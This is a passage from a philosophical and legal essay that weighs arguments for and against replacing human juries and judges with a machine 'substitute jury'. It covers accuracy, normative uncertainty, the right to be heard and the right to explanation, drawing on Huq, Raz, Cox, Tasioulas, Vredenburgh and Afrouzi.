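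Another reply is that machines need not be rigid. Attempts to make GPT-4o more sympathetic failed, but Wu's results show that models can give very different verdicts when they play different jurors. A system could presumably learn to take account of hardship or remorse. Its designers would then have to decide in advance how much these should count, or let the system decide. Deciding in advance looks like codified justice with more rules. Letting the system decide would give it a kind of discretion, and a critic who still objected would be objecting to who exercises discretion rather than to a lack of it.

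A machine might also decide what happened, while a person decides whether the law's usual response would be too harsh. Accuracy could then be the standard for finding facts, and there would still be room for mercy. But many charges don't separate neatly into these two questions. In the North Carolina case, a complete film of the robbery would have shown where the boy stood and how he looked at the victim, but someone would still have had to decide whether standing there in that way amounted to helping.

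## The case that only the quality of the decision matters

Some legal scholars think that if a machine could also make judgments of that kind well, nobody would have a good reason to insist on a human. According to this better-decision argument, people are owed the best available decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

If only the quality of a decision matters, people have no right to a human decision, meaning a right to have a human make certain decisions about them even if a machine would decide better. Some law already partly supports such a right. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computed risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised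 in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq asked what might justify a right like this and found no general justification for it.

### The premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who objects to machine decisions is defending some value, such as accuracy, equal treatment or dignity.
2. One can state that value without mentioning human beings.
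3. A machine could serve the value as well as a human does, or better. Whether a given machine does so is a technical question.
4. Where a machine does serve the value better, the value gives no reason to prefer a human.
5. So people have a claim to the decision that best serves these values, and no further claim to a human one.

The argument works by elimination, so a single value that only a human can serve would defeat it. It depends mostly on the second premise, which is too easy to satisfy. For example, an injured person wants an apology to acknowledge the wrong. That description doesn't mention the person who caused the injury, yet an acknowledgment from a passing stranger would be no substitute. A defender of the argument therefore has to show, for each value, that describing it without mentioning humans leaves nothing out.

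### Huq's four grounds

Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, shares Huq's conclusion and quotes many of his replies to them in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024).

People may decide some kinds of case more accurately than machines do, but this varies with the case and the machine, so accuracy can't support a general right to a human decision. Insisting on humans can also do harm. In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes under community pressure. The people who took over choosing the pipes found defective ones at a far lower rate.

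Huq also discusses a case that seems to favour humans. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq responds that people in such cases are due "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". That is a sensible long-run policy, but it would have helped later applicants more than Taylor.

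A second ground is people's interest in taking part in decisions about themselves and in hearing reasons. Huq replies that an untrained defendant may find the criminal courts as baffling as any algorithm. He responds similarly to the concern about dignity, arguing that a hurried official who looks over your failings, and who may simply dislike you, can be more humiliating than a machine with no opinion of you. This is a good reply to anyone who, like D'Amato, treats dehumanization as a feeling, but a weaker one to Weizenbaum, who did not treat it that way.

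The third ground is that machines don't reason about the individual in front of them. Huq points out that people have already made many judgments before a machine handles its first case, because they chose its data and its goals. In a passage quoted in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox 2026), he calls the lack of reasoned judgment in machine decisions "something of an optical illusion". He concludes that the critics want human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has the person's case. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't answer a defendant who complains that "no human weighed the evidence against me", because the legislators and engineers who made the many choices about the substitute jury knew nothing about that defendant.

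Lastly, Huq considers effects on people other than the one being judged, especially on who holds power in society. He finds no secure basis for the right in these effects either. Harm to society may well be a reason to limit the use of machines, but it is hard to see why it should give a defendant a personal right to a human decision when the machine would treat him better.

Huq has in mind decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail. He does not propose replacing juries, and he says that many matters that now go to trial fall outside this group. He would also keep machines away from morally charged judgments and from any task where there is no suitable quantity to predict. Cox doubts that the moral exception will last. It partly reflected what machines could do in 2020, and language models can now at least imitate moral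 reasoning. The other exception may be harder to overcome, because courts have no independent way to check who is guilty.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than forecasters, who apply it to a system if, for example, the events it rates as 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Huq's sense also includes due process, privacy and equality, and people could enforce the right in court.

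Huq's right sets a standard that machines must meet. Coglianese restates it as a right to a better decision, which could entitle someone to a human or a machine, depending on which decides better. He expects that people may one day demand a right to be judged by a machine. In the invented case, an innocent defendant would have good reason to demand one, since the substitute jury is less likely to convict him.

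"Better" also has to mean better on average. The machine may give some defendants a wrong verdict where a jury would have been right, but nobody can identify them beforehand. The state can offer everyone the procedure that is more likely to reach the right verdict. A right to a better decision is therefore, in practice, a right to whichever procedure tends to produce better decisions.

### How to tell which decision is better

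American civil procedure has two main aims, accuracy and efficiency. Hasday (2025) argues in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* that the law nearly always puts accuracy first, giving it up only where a slight gain would cost far too much. Writers on robot judges have tended to start from efficiency instead, asking whether a machine is accurate enough to be worth the savings. Hasday thinks the case for machines would be much stronger if they were more accurate as well as cheaper, since courts would not have to trade accuracy for savings. The substitute jury has both advantages.

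Under this framework, only accuracy and cost matter. Hasday notes that some scholars would also sacrifice accuracy to let the parties participate, and that this is controversial. He uses baseball to test whether people could reasonably object to a change that everyone agrees improves accuracy. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong. A tracking system used in the top minor league does much better, as even its critics admit. Some people still object to it, including a columnist who thought baseball was better off living with missed calls than changing in ways nobody can foresee. But nobody should enjoy a court's fallibility the way spectators may enjoy an umpire's as part of the game.

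The baseball case is more useful for showing that accuracy depends on the standard used to judge it. Under the written rule, a pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through a three-dimensional zone over home plate. Umpires usually call a ball when the pitch only clips the bottom front edge of the zone, and players and fans expect them to. A machine that follows the written rule will call that pitch a strike, so we have to choose between the rule and the practice before we can say which call is wrong.

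Hasday's other ways of showing that a machine is more accurate don't require everyone to agree. One is to compare how often machines and lower-court judges reach the same decisions as the judges who hear the appeals. Another is to argue from how the machine decides. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, a majority of voters is more likely to be right than any one of them if each is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. If three such judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority of the three is right 89.6% of the time. A machine that reliably reproduced what most qualified judges would decide should therefore be more accurate than a single judge. It would filter out individual lapses but repeat any mistake that most judges share.

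Volokh would judge a system by its output, not its method, and he proposes a test for doing so. A machine and ten or so average professionals do the same set of tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing who produced them. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average human. It needn't match the best professionals, because courts can't fill every post with them. For legal rulings, he would have the experts grade how persuasive the written opinions are, because he reasons that an expert who is persuaded has concluded that the result is right.

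Persuasiveness is a doubtful measure of quality, because a skilful enough writer could persuade the same panel of either result, depending on which opinion it read. Volokh partly guards against this by having the machine draft the best argument for every outcome and then choose the most persuasive. But the choice would still favour whichever side is easier to argue well, and that side may be wrong.

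Juries don't normally give reasons, so for them Volokh would test factual accuracy instead, using scripted cases in which the organizers know which witnesses are lying. He also allows that someone who values juries as a democratic institution might want criminal defendants to be able to insist on human jurors, though he adds that the desire for accuracy might outweigh the desire for a community's judgment. Someone who thought that only the output mattered would see no need to weigh the two against each other.

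### Instrumentalism

Someone who accepts the better-decision argument can still care about procedure. Huq includes due process among the values a machine must respect, and one could believe both that defendants are owed a hearing and that a machine could give them one. Instrumentalism, a more radical view, holds that a decision procedure is justified only by the quality of its results.

The philosopher Richard Arneson defends this view about democracy in *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003). A vote gives its holder some power over other people. Arneson argues that nobody is entitled to power over others for its own sake, so people should have a vote only if this leads to better results, chiefly better protection of everyone's moral rights. If another system protected those rights better, voters would have no complaint about losing their share of power.

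This applies even more directly to jurors, who have far more power over one defendant than a voter has over anyone. A defender of juries might say that jurors had the authority to be wrong, but Arneson would deny it. On his view, jurors have authority because it does more good for the people they judge than the alternatives would, and only as long as it does. Many philosophers reject this view about voting because they think citizens are owed an equal say. But a defendant has no equal say in his own jury's verdict, so the comparison with voting isn't enough by itself to defend the jury.

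### Raz's two conditions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of authority that supports algorithmic decisions in a different way. According to his normal justification thesis, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person usually has authority over someone else if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following his directives than by relying on her own judgment. For example, a patient has reasons to get well and to avoid poisoning herself, and she will probably act on them better by taking the dose her pharmacist sets than by working it out herself.

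In the case of the substitute jury, the judge who passes sentence, the prison staff and the public all have reason to punish the guilty and leave the innocent alone. They would do so more often by following the machine than by following juries, so the thesis favours giving the machine authority over them.

The defendant is in a different position because he usually knows whether he did it. The verdict is no better a guide to what happened than his own memory, and it is a worse one if the machine convicts him when he is innocent. He may have a more general reason to support a good system for settling accusations, and the machine is a better system than the jury. But its authority over him would then depend on what he owes to other people.

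Raz also held, in *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), that a directive can bind people only if it is someone's view of how they ought to behave, or at least is presented as one. If the algorithm has no views, its verdict can bind people only as somebody else's view, perhaps the legislature's. Yet the legislature has no view about whether a particular defendant committed a burglary. An instrumentalist can reply that an accurate verdict, like an accurate thermometer reading, is worth relying on whether or not anybody holds it as a view.

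In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz paired the normal justification thesis with an independence condition, under which authority is justified only over matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing whom to marry plausibly fails this condition. Even if a matchmaker would choose better, most people have good reason to choose for themselves, because part of a marriage's value comes from having chosen it.

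A verdict on another person doesn't seem to be such a matter. Someone who marries badly suffers much of the harm themselves, but when a jury convicts an innocent man, the harm falls on him rather than the jurors. Keeping human juries in the invented case means convicting 30 more innocent people out of every 1,000 defendants. It would be outrageous to tell those 30 that we accepted their imprisonment so that jurors could make up their own minds.

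The condition has more force if it applies to a political community rather than an individual juror. Perhaps it matters that a people decides for itself whom to condemn, just as it matters that it governs itself. The condition also has more force when the verdict includes a moral judgment, such as whether a frightened person reacted reasonably. Many people think there is something wrong with taking one's moral views from an expert, even a reliable one. Still, both points have to outweigh the same 30 wrongful convictions. Adults may accept serious losses in order to run their own lives, but it takes a much stronger argument to justify imposing such losses on someone else.

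### What is wrong with tossing a coin

The coin-tossing judge is a hard case for anyone who thinks only results matter, because the result was right. An instrumentalist will answer that we should assess the practice rather than the single toss. The judge acted badly by using an unreliable method, just as a drunk driver acts badly even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

The coin's unreliability explains an innocent defendant's complaint very well, but it explains a guilty defendant's complaint less well. Suppose the coin convicts a man who did commit the crime. The toss gave him a 50% chance of going free, when a human jury would have given him 10%, so it improved his chances. If unreliability is the only thing wrong with the coin, he has no complaint of his own.

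A proceduralist thinks the judge wronged the man even though the verdict was correct. Convicting someone means publicly declaring that he committed the crime and punishing him for it, and the judge had no basis for that declaration. The court would have treated the man the same way if he had been innocent.

The instrumentalist could reply that we sympathize with the guilty man out of habit. We rightly hate deciding verdicts by coin toss, and we carry that feeling over to a case where the toss harmed nobody. That is possible, so it helps to consider a case in which ignoring the evidence gives *good* results. Suppose the police have become so careful that 999 in 1,000 defendants are guilty. We can then compare the substitute jury, with its usual error rates, to a court that convicts everyone without a hearing.

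| Per 1,000 defendants, 999 of them guilty | Substitute jury | Convicting everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent but convicted | 0.05 | 1 |
| Guilty but acquitted | 49.95 | 0 |
| Total, counting a wrongful conviction as ten mistakes | 50.45 | 10 |

Convicting everybody gives better results here, even if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. An instrumentalist can reply that the police would soon become careless if every arrest led to a conviction, which is very likely true. But most people would object to such a court before thinking about the police. They would say that each of the 1,000 was entitled to have somebody, or something, look at the evidence against him in particular, and if they are right, instrumentalism is false.

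However, the substitute jury's verdicts do depend on the evidence in each case. The examples of the coin-tossing judge and the court that convicts everybody show at most that a verdict must depend on the evidence about this defendant. So one can reject instrumentalism because of the coin-tossing judge and still accept the substitute jury. To use the coin example as an objection to the machine, one would need to add that someone must understand the evidence or be moved by it as a reason.

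The coin itself isn't the problem either. Cox describes a case in which someone hacks a runaway driverless car and steers it into a cyclist to save a van full of students, and the cyclist sues. After studying the lawsuit, the judge is evenly torn between two theories of the law. Under each theory, ruling the other way would be a serious mistake, and he has no more reason to trust one than the other. Cox argues that he may rationally toss a coin, though he couldn't sensibly say so in his opinion. This judge has considered everything the parties put to him, and the coin only settles the question his reasoning left open. In a criminal trial, a juror who is evenly torn about what happened doesn't need a coin, because the standard of proof requires her to acquit. That standard doesn't settle the matter when she is torn about what the law ought to excuse.

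### Cox's objection from uncertainty about what is better

Cox thinks supporters of the better-decision argument make two mistakes. They assume that we know what a better decision is, and that when we don't know, we should pick the most plausible standard and build it into the machine.

Her objection is based on normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what to want that remains even when all the facts are known. She distinguishes this from two problems that often accompany it. The first is that people can disagree about what a machine should do, though someone with nobody to disagree with can still be unsure. The second is that it is hard to give a machine instructions that match what one wants. In one of her illustrations, children tell a robot to make sure that they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts the children in the trash. The children knew what they wanted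 and failed to say it, so their problem wasn't normative uncertainty.

In her simplest example, the designers of a robot judge have two theories of what judges ought to do. They have 51% confidence in Theory 1 and 49% in Theory 2. In one lawsuit the theories have these implications:

| | Theory 1 (51%) | Theory 2 (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the plaintiff | Acceptable | Right |
| Rule for the defendant | Acceptable | A mistake |

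If the designers build in Theory 1 because it is more plausible, the robot may rule for the defendant, since Theory 1 permits either ruling. That would be irrational, because a ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable whichever theory is true, while a ruling for the defendant has a 49% chance of being a mistake. In decision theory, ruling for the plaintiff dominates ruling for the defendant, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. The robot can't take this into account because its designers left out Theory 2.

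A second example concerns the stakes, and it carries over easily to a criminal court. Suppose a father steals medicine for his sick child. A conscientious decision-maker is 90% confident that courts should convict whenever the prosecution proves theft, and 10% confident that they should acquit people driven by this sort of need. On the strict theory, acquitting him is a minor mistake. On the lenient theory, convicting him is a terrible one. Say that the minor mistake costs 1 and the terrible one costs 20. Then:

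expected cost of acquitting = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

expected cost of convicting = 0.1 × 20 = 2

Acquitting is better whenever the terrible mistake is more than nine times as bad as the minor one, even though the strict theory is probably correct. A machine built on the strict theory would convict every time.

This affects the original comparison between the substitute jury and human juries. If the machine errs only where juries err, it convicts 40 guilty people whom juries would have acquitted, and some of those acquittals may have been justified acts of mercy. Each acquittal we reclassify as correct removes one mistake from the juries' total and adds one to the machine's. The totals are equal, at 85 each, when 35 of the 40 are reclassified, so the machine still makes fewer mistakes unless nearly all those acquittals were justified. Its advantage shrinks faster, though, if convicting someone who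 deserved mercy is worse than an ordinary error.

Cox's objection is much weaker when the only question is who broke into the house. The machine that replaces the jury convicts fewer innocent people and acquits fewer guilty ones, so it is better however one weighs those two errors. Her own principle of dominance therefore supports using the machine in such cases.

### Replies on the machine's behalf

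The most direct reply, which Cox herself discusses, is that a machine needn't have a single fixed objective. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig have criticized what they call the standard model, in which engineers give a machine a complete objective to pursue. They favour machines designed to serve human objectives while remaining uncertain what these are. In the assistance games that researchers use to study this idea, that uncertainty gives the machine an incentive to act cautiously and to check what the person wants. Cox accepts that such machines might be suitable even for courts, but adds that they work only in conversation with people, which brings humans back into the decision.

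One could try to leave the humans out by giving the machine several moral theories, a degree of confidence in each, and a rule for weighing them, but no one knows the right rule. The calculation about the stolen medicine assumed that one can measure the strict theory's mistakes and the lenient theory's mistakes on the same scale, and rival moral theories have no common scale. Cox says that neither she nor anyone else has a solution. If so, human judges don't have one either. If wise judges handle this uncertainty well by a method that people could describe, engineers could try to copy it. If they rely on a skill that nobody can describe, we would need evidence that they have it, and that jurors have it too.

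Cox's examples also rely on a machine that follows programmed rules, which she chose for clarity and doesn't think anyone would build. A language model, which has no list of rules with one theory at the top, can produce text that discusses both theories of the stolen medicine and gives a confidence level for each. But its verdicts may not follow from that text, as the models' handling of reasonable doubt in the North Carolina mock trial suggests.

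Another reply is that people also settle things in advance, often wisely. Drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels, because someone who decides afresh each time risks crashing. A self-driving car that follows such a rule may do badly when it meets a kangaroo, but if kangaroos are rare, it may still be safer than a human driver. Legislatures also set standards in advance when they define self-defence for every future trial, and courts apply this approach when they instruct jurors on the definition. If fixing a standard under uncertainty were always irrational, most law would be irrational.

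Cox doesn't think it always is. She thinks we should ask how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice, rather than whether humans or machines are better. A broad scope suits driving, where there is no time to deliberate and the aim is to avoid dilemmas. A narrower scope may suit courts, because part of their job is to face hard cases when they arrive. The drawback of a narrow scope is that different juries will resolve the same uncertainty differently, so one father goes to prison for stealing medicine while another who did the same goes free.

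Cox's complaint is also about the quality of decisions, since she thinks a fixed standard leads to worse ones. It is not an objection to machines as such. Human experts ordered to apply the strict theory would treat the father exactly as the robot does, and her criticism would not apply to a machine that weighed both theories sensibly. Someone who believes that only quality matters could accept everything she says and conclude that it is harder to establish which decisions are better than Huq and Coglianese suppose.

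But one part of Cox's argument concerns more than the result. A defendant may raise something about his case that nobody had thought of, and it may change a listener's view of the theories themselves, including which of them should have been built into the machine. Cox suggests that taking the individual seriously means remaining open to this. If the designers have already settled which theories to build in, the machine can register the new fact, but the defendant can't use it to argue that they chose wrongly.

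## The claim to be heard and to be given reasons

A defendant who wants to argue that a machine jury applies the wrong standard needs someone or something that will consider her argument and can change the verdict. Many people think a court owes her a hearing and reasons for its verdict, even if neither makes the verdict more accurate. If they are right, a machine jury could wrong her even when its verdict is correct.

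Suppose the police find a woman's fingerprints on a window frame in a burgled house. She says she helped the owner repair the frame in April. She may want a chance to tell her story before the court decides, and a decision-maker that understands it. If she loses, she may also want to know the reasons that actually decided the case.

A court can meet one of these claims without meeting the others. A judge who dozes through her testimony has let her speak but hasn't understood her. Jurors who follow every word and then announce only "guilty" have understood her but given her no reasons. Another court might give her ten pages of reasons that played no part in its decision. We can find out which of these claims a machine could meet by giving the substitute jury whatever it lacks and asking what she could still complain about.

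### The chance to speak

The substitute jury receives the evidence a jury would hear, including her testimony. Suppose it also asks her follow-up questions, such as what tools she used in April and who saw her there, which most juries don't do because lawyers normally ask the questions. If her answers can change the verdict, it is hard to see what her chance to speak still lacks. If she objects that talking to a machine isn't talking to anyone, her complaint is about whether it understands her.

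It is less clear whether the court owes her a hearing for its own sake. Suppose a film shows her climbing through the window. Most people would still object to convicting her without letting her speak. An instrumentalist, who values hearings only because they improve verdicts, can agree, because cases that look hopeless sometimes aren't, and officials who may skip hearings in hopeless cases will start judging more cases hopeless. The two views give different answers only if hearings make verdicts worse.

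Suppose hearings raise the substitute jury's mistakes from 50 to 60 per 1,000 defendants. If the ten extra mistakes are all acquittals of guilty people who lied skilfully, many would accept them in order to hear everyone. But if they are all convictions of innocent people who testified badly because they were nervous, hearings double the number of innocent people convicted, from 10 to 20, and few would insist on hearings. The claim to speak seems to have some weight of its own, but not enough to justify doubling wrongful convictions.

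The second case can also be solved easily, by letting defendants choose whether to testify. If the hearing is for the defendant's sake, she can decline it. That is a reason for the machine's designers to offer hearings, but not for anyone to replace the machine.

### Plato's two doctors

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas (2023) argues that human judging has value beyond its results. He begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, work by trial and error, prescribe without listening or explaining, and rush off to the next patient. Free doctors investigate how the illness began, learn from the patient, teach him what they can, and prescribe nothing until he consents. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should have preambles explaining their purpose. Tasioulas likens the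 slave doctor to a machine-learning system trained on many past cases.

Plato's free doctor probably cures more people because he listens to them, so the passage doesn't separate his good manner from his good results. If the slave doctor cured twice as many, a seriously ill person might well choose him and still feel that something was missing. Both doctors are also human, so being human doesn't guarantee the free doctor's virtues. A jury, like the slave doctor, doesn't explain its decisions.

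Tasioulas chooses ground that should favour machines. He sets aside mercy, equity and democracy, and considers only whether officials apply the law as they announced it. He has appeal judges in mind, but most of his argument carries over to verdicts. In steps:

1. The rule of law requires officials to apply the law they have announced.
2. This requirement mainly serves to respect people's rational autonomy, meaning their capacity to step back from their impulses, weigh reasons and act on their own judgment.
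3. Respect for that capacity depends on how an official reaches a decision as well as on whether the decision fits the law.
4. To respect it fully, a decision-maker must decide for legal reasons and give them (explainability), must take responsibility for the decision (answerability), and must exercise the same capacity as the person judged (reciprocity).
5. AI systems lack this capacity.
6. So their decisions fall short of the rule of law even when every one of them is legally correct.

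An instrumentalist will deny the third step, and Tasioulas dismisses that denial as obviously wrong. An example supports him better. Suppose a judge takes a bribe from the side that happens to be legally in the right, and rules for it because of the money. The ruling fits the law only by accident, and the losing side has some reason to feel that its case was never judged on the law. As with the coin-tossing judge, an instrumentalist will reply that bribery is a bad practice because it usually produces bad rulings.

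The fifth step could stop being true. Tasioulas defends it by pointing out that even the more general systems Stuart Russell anticipates would pursue whatever goal people gave them, such as making paper clips, without assessing whether it was worth pursuing. If a system could assess that and act on the result, he would need another argument.

### What a faithful explanation would need

Tasioulas, drawing on an essay by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, argues that when a court gives reasons, it helps the losing party understand what the decision means and challenge it. The reasons also show her that the court engaged with her arguments and that its decision matched the law by more than coincidence.

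He then separates four ways a machine's explanation can fail. There may be no explanation available, because a company keeps its system secret or because even its makers can't work out what it did. If one is available, it may be too technical for ordinary people to follow. These are serious defects in real systems, but a legislature could refuse to use a system that had them.

An explanation of a decision can also be clear and true without justifying it. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. A system called Lex Machina forecasts the outcomes of American patent cases from information such as the names of the judges and law firms. If the substitute jury convicted the woman because of who her lawyer was, knowing that this method usually worked would be little comfort to her.

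A machine may print a sound legal justification that had no effect on its verdict. Sometimes a separate program writes the justification afterwards. Tasioulas calls such a justification "fool's gold", but Volokh would accept it, since he asks only that an artificial judge give good reasons supporting its ruling.

Suppose the substitute jury avoids all four failures. It convicts the woman because her fingerprints lie on top of paint that the owner applied in June, two months after the repair she describes. Its written explanation gives this reason in plain words, and it would have acquitted her if the prints had been under the paint. Her lawyer can test this by running the system again with only that fact changed, which nobody can do with a jury. The test isn't conclusive, because it shows that the paint mattered but not why. It still gives her better evidence of what decided her case than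 a jury verdict would.

Tasioulas allows that older, rule-based AI might overcome the problems of explanation, since people can state its rules in ordinary language. If so, a defendant's claim to be given the true reasons does not by itself require a human decision-maker.

### A right to explanation without a right to a human

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) reaches a similar position from a general account of rights. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do, and requires it to meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

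Vredenburgh has in mind people's interest in informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to put their interests to those in power, plan their lives around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this. He wakes up under arrest, never learns the charge, and is executed a year later. She sees a milder version in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 set out to improve its schools and adopted a complex, proprietary model to evaluate teachers. The city fired some teachers based on the model's output, and they could find nobody to explain why.

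Vredenburgh distinguishes three ways of explaining an action. An intentional explanation gives the reasons that moved the person who acted. A causal explanation gives whatever brought the action about, as when Aruna fails to collect a friend from the airport because she is ill. A normative explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of the action. Vredenburgh argues for a right to causal and normative explanations based on rules, but not to intentional ones, so the right does not require a decision-maker with motives. She also says that her complaint applies beyond algorithms, since a bureaucracy staffed entirely by people can be just as opaque.

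The woman with the fingerprints is better off than Josef K., because she knows the charge and can read the law. But if a machine or a jury tells her only that she is guilty, she can't tell where the reasoning went wrong. The right to explanation therefore counts against ordinary jury verdicts as well as opaque machines, and a substitute jury that gave faithful reasons would respect it better than a human jury does.

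Part of this right depends on the possibility of error, because an infallible substitute jury would leave no mistakes to correct. The woman would still need to know the law in advance, but she could learn it from published statutes and past decisions, without an explanation of her own verdict. Vredenburgh also cares about people's control over institutions they can't avoid, which would matter even with an infallible jury. But when a court makes mistakes, an explanation is most urgently needed to help someone find them.

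### Predicting a judge's ruling

Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that no explanation of this kind would be enough, because a machine that perfectly predicts a good judge still isn't judging. He borrows a Martian from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that lives in a universe where physics determines everything and can predict every word of a ruling by calculating where particles of ink will land. Afrouzi adds a "syntax monster", which predicts the same ruling from patterns in existing texts, in a universe where those patterns determine all future texts.

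People in each universe make these creatures their judges, and each creature rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only say that particles were arranged in a way that would have led a human judge to make this ruling, and the monster can only cite patterns in texts. Neither even tries to justify taking Tom's money, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and leave.

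The argument needs three premises:

1. In any legal system worth having, a judge must reach the right result on grounds that at least aim to justify it.
2. AI systems reach their results through statistical correlations, and perhaps causal inferences, however accurate they become.
3. Correlations and causes can explain or predict a ruling, but they don't aim to justify it.

It follows that a machine's ruling is defective even if it matches a good judge's word for word. The reasons printed in the ruling don't fix this, because the ruling wasn't based on them. A human judge could supply a proper basis by deciding the whole case from scratch, but then the machine's ruling would be unnecessary.

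Afrouzi does not object to prediction in general. The monster could take over an economist's market forecasts, since the economist also relies on causes and correlations. Afrouzi also exempts traffic lights and breathalysers, because the demand comes from the law and the device only supplies a condition in it. For example, the law requires drivers to stop when the light is red, and the light turning red meets that condition.

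This exemption creates a problem for his argument. A legislature could require courts by statute to punish anyone the substitute jury finds guilty. The demand would then come from the law, and the machine would supply a fact, much as a breathalyser does. That description seems reasonable when the only dispute is about who climbed through the window. It is much less convincing when the defendant claims self-defence, because no statute defines reasonable fear as a measurable quantity, as the law does for the alcohol a breathalyser detects.

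The substitute jury also has a different aim from the monster. Its verdicts differ from those of human juries in at least 70 of the 1,000 invented cases, so it can't simply be predicting what they would say. Afrouzi thinks a machine that "decides" legal cases really predicts what people would regard as correct, but he makes an exception for predictions about facts that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Whether the woman broke into the house is such a fact.

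His second premise is also open to dispute. The Martian can predict a human judge from physics, yet the judge still has reasons. Afrouzi explains that human reasoning happens at a higher level than the activity of brain cells, and that most philosophers don't think it reduces to that activity. In a computer, he says, the statistical process is already the higher level, and it does reduce to the electronics. A critic can ask why a statistical system couldn't also respond to reasons at a still higher level. The syntax monster example doesn't settle this, because Afrouzi stipulates that the monster only matches patterns. His argument doesn't depend on machines being unconscious, and he is willing to grant that they might understand their own judgments.

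### Verdicts without reasons

Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, which is a problem for the view that a valid decision needs reasons. Afrouzi calls this a powerful objection and sketches three replies without fully defending any of them. One is that juries settle questions of fact, and correlations are a suitable basis for settling those. He accepts that this reply would also permit a machine juror, and says that may not be a terrible outcome. The other two replies rely on each juror having reasons for her vote, even though those reasons stay secret and may differ from other jurors' reasons. If all three replies fail, he would limit his case against AI judges to trials without a jury.

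The replies about secret reasons work better as defences of individual jurors than of juries as groups. Even if every member of a group has good reasons, the group may have none that explain its verdict. Suppose three lay judges decide by majority whether the woman is guilty of burglary, which in this court requires that she entered the house and meant to steal.

| | Did she enter? | Did she mean to steal? | Verdict |
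|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Guilty |
| Second judge | Yes | No | Not guilty |
| Third judge | No | Yes | Not guilty |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Not guilty |

Most of the judges believe that she entered, and most believe that she meant to steal, yet most vote to acquit her. Each judge could explain their own vote, but the court couldn't explain its verdict by listing what most of its members believe. The law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this difficulty for courts with several members. Cox suggests that it can also arise for a single judge who is unsure which of three legal theories to follow.

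The woman also wants to know why she lost, and she can't find out if the jurors' reasons are secret. She can be sure only that they had reasons of some kind, and has to trust that those reasons were good. That trust is harder to justify because juries have treated black defendants differently depending on who was in the jury pool.

### The honest judge who leaves out the coin toss

Critics of machines want what Cox calls an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are the reasons that actually produced it. A judge who rules against people because he finds them unattractive, and then cites sound law, does not give one. Cox argues that even honest, conscientious judges often fail to give one in their written judgments.

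Her simple case is the lawsuit over the runaway driverless car, which Turner steered into a cyclist, Primo. Cox gives the evenly torn judge, Hugh Mann, these options:

- Ruling A: Primo wins, because the defence of public necessity doesn't cover using one person as a mere means of saving others.
- Ruling B: Turner wins, because public necessity is a complete defence.
- Ruling B*: Turner wins for the reason in Ruling B, and the opinion adds that the case was hard and the judge tossed a coin.

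| | Theory 1 (50%) | Theory 2 (50%) | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling A | Right | Obviously wrong | 50% |
| Ruling B | Obviously wrong | Right | 50% |
| Ruling B* | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong | 0% |

Rulings A and B look equally good to Mann, so he tosses a coin, and it favours Turner. He should not publish Ruling B*, because neither theory allows that the case was a coin toss. Each holds that the case has a clear answer, though they disagree about what it is. To have any chance of being right, he has to publish Ruling B without mentioning the coin. His opinion then gives a legal reason for Turner's victory, although the coin decided between her and Primo.

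Cox doesn't think much depends on the coin or the perfect balance. Mann might break the tie by asking which party could more easily bear the loss, or he might be more confident in one theory and weigh the stakes under each. He would often have the same reason to leave this out of his opinion. Even in an easy case, where every theory he takes seriously gives the same answer, his opinion wouldn't reveal which theory he follows or what he would do when they diverge. Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations gives no reason to prefer human judges, whatever it implies about machines. She doesn't claim that the judges do anything wrong.

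Her result depends on a candid opinion being unacceptable under both theories. Someone who thinks courts owe the parties their true reasons would reject this and say Ruling B is also defective. Judges occasionally admit that they can't fully explain themselves. In 1964 Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court wrote of obscenity that "I know it when I see it", a remark he later regretted.

Mann's opinion is also better than the syntax monster's. He considered the legal arguments, which left him with two possible rulings, and he thinks the reason he gives has an even chance of being correct. A critic of machines could therefore require only that the stated reasons contributed to the decision. Mann would pass that test, even though Primo, who lost because of the toss, never hears about it. A machine whose explanation came from a separate program afterwards would fail, but a better machine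 could pass.

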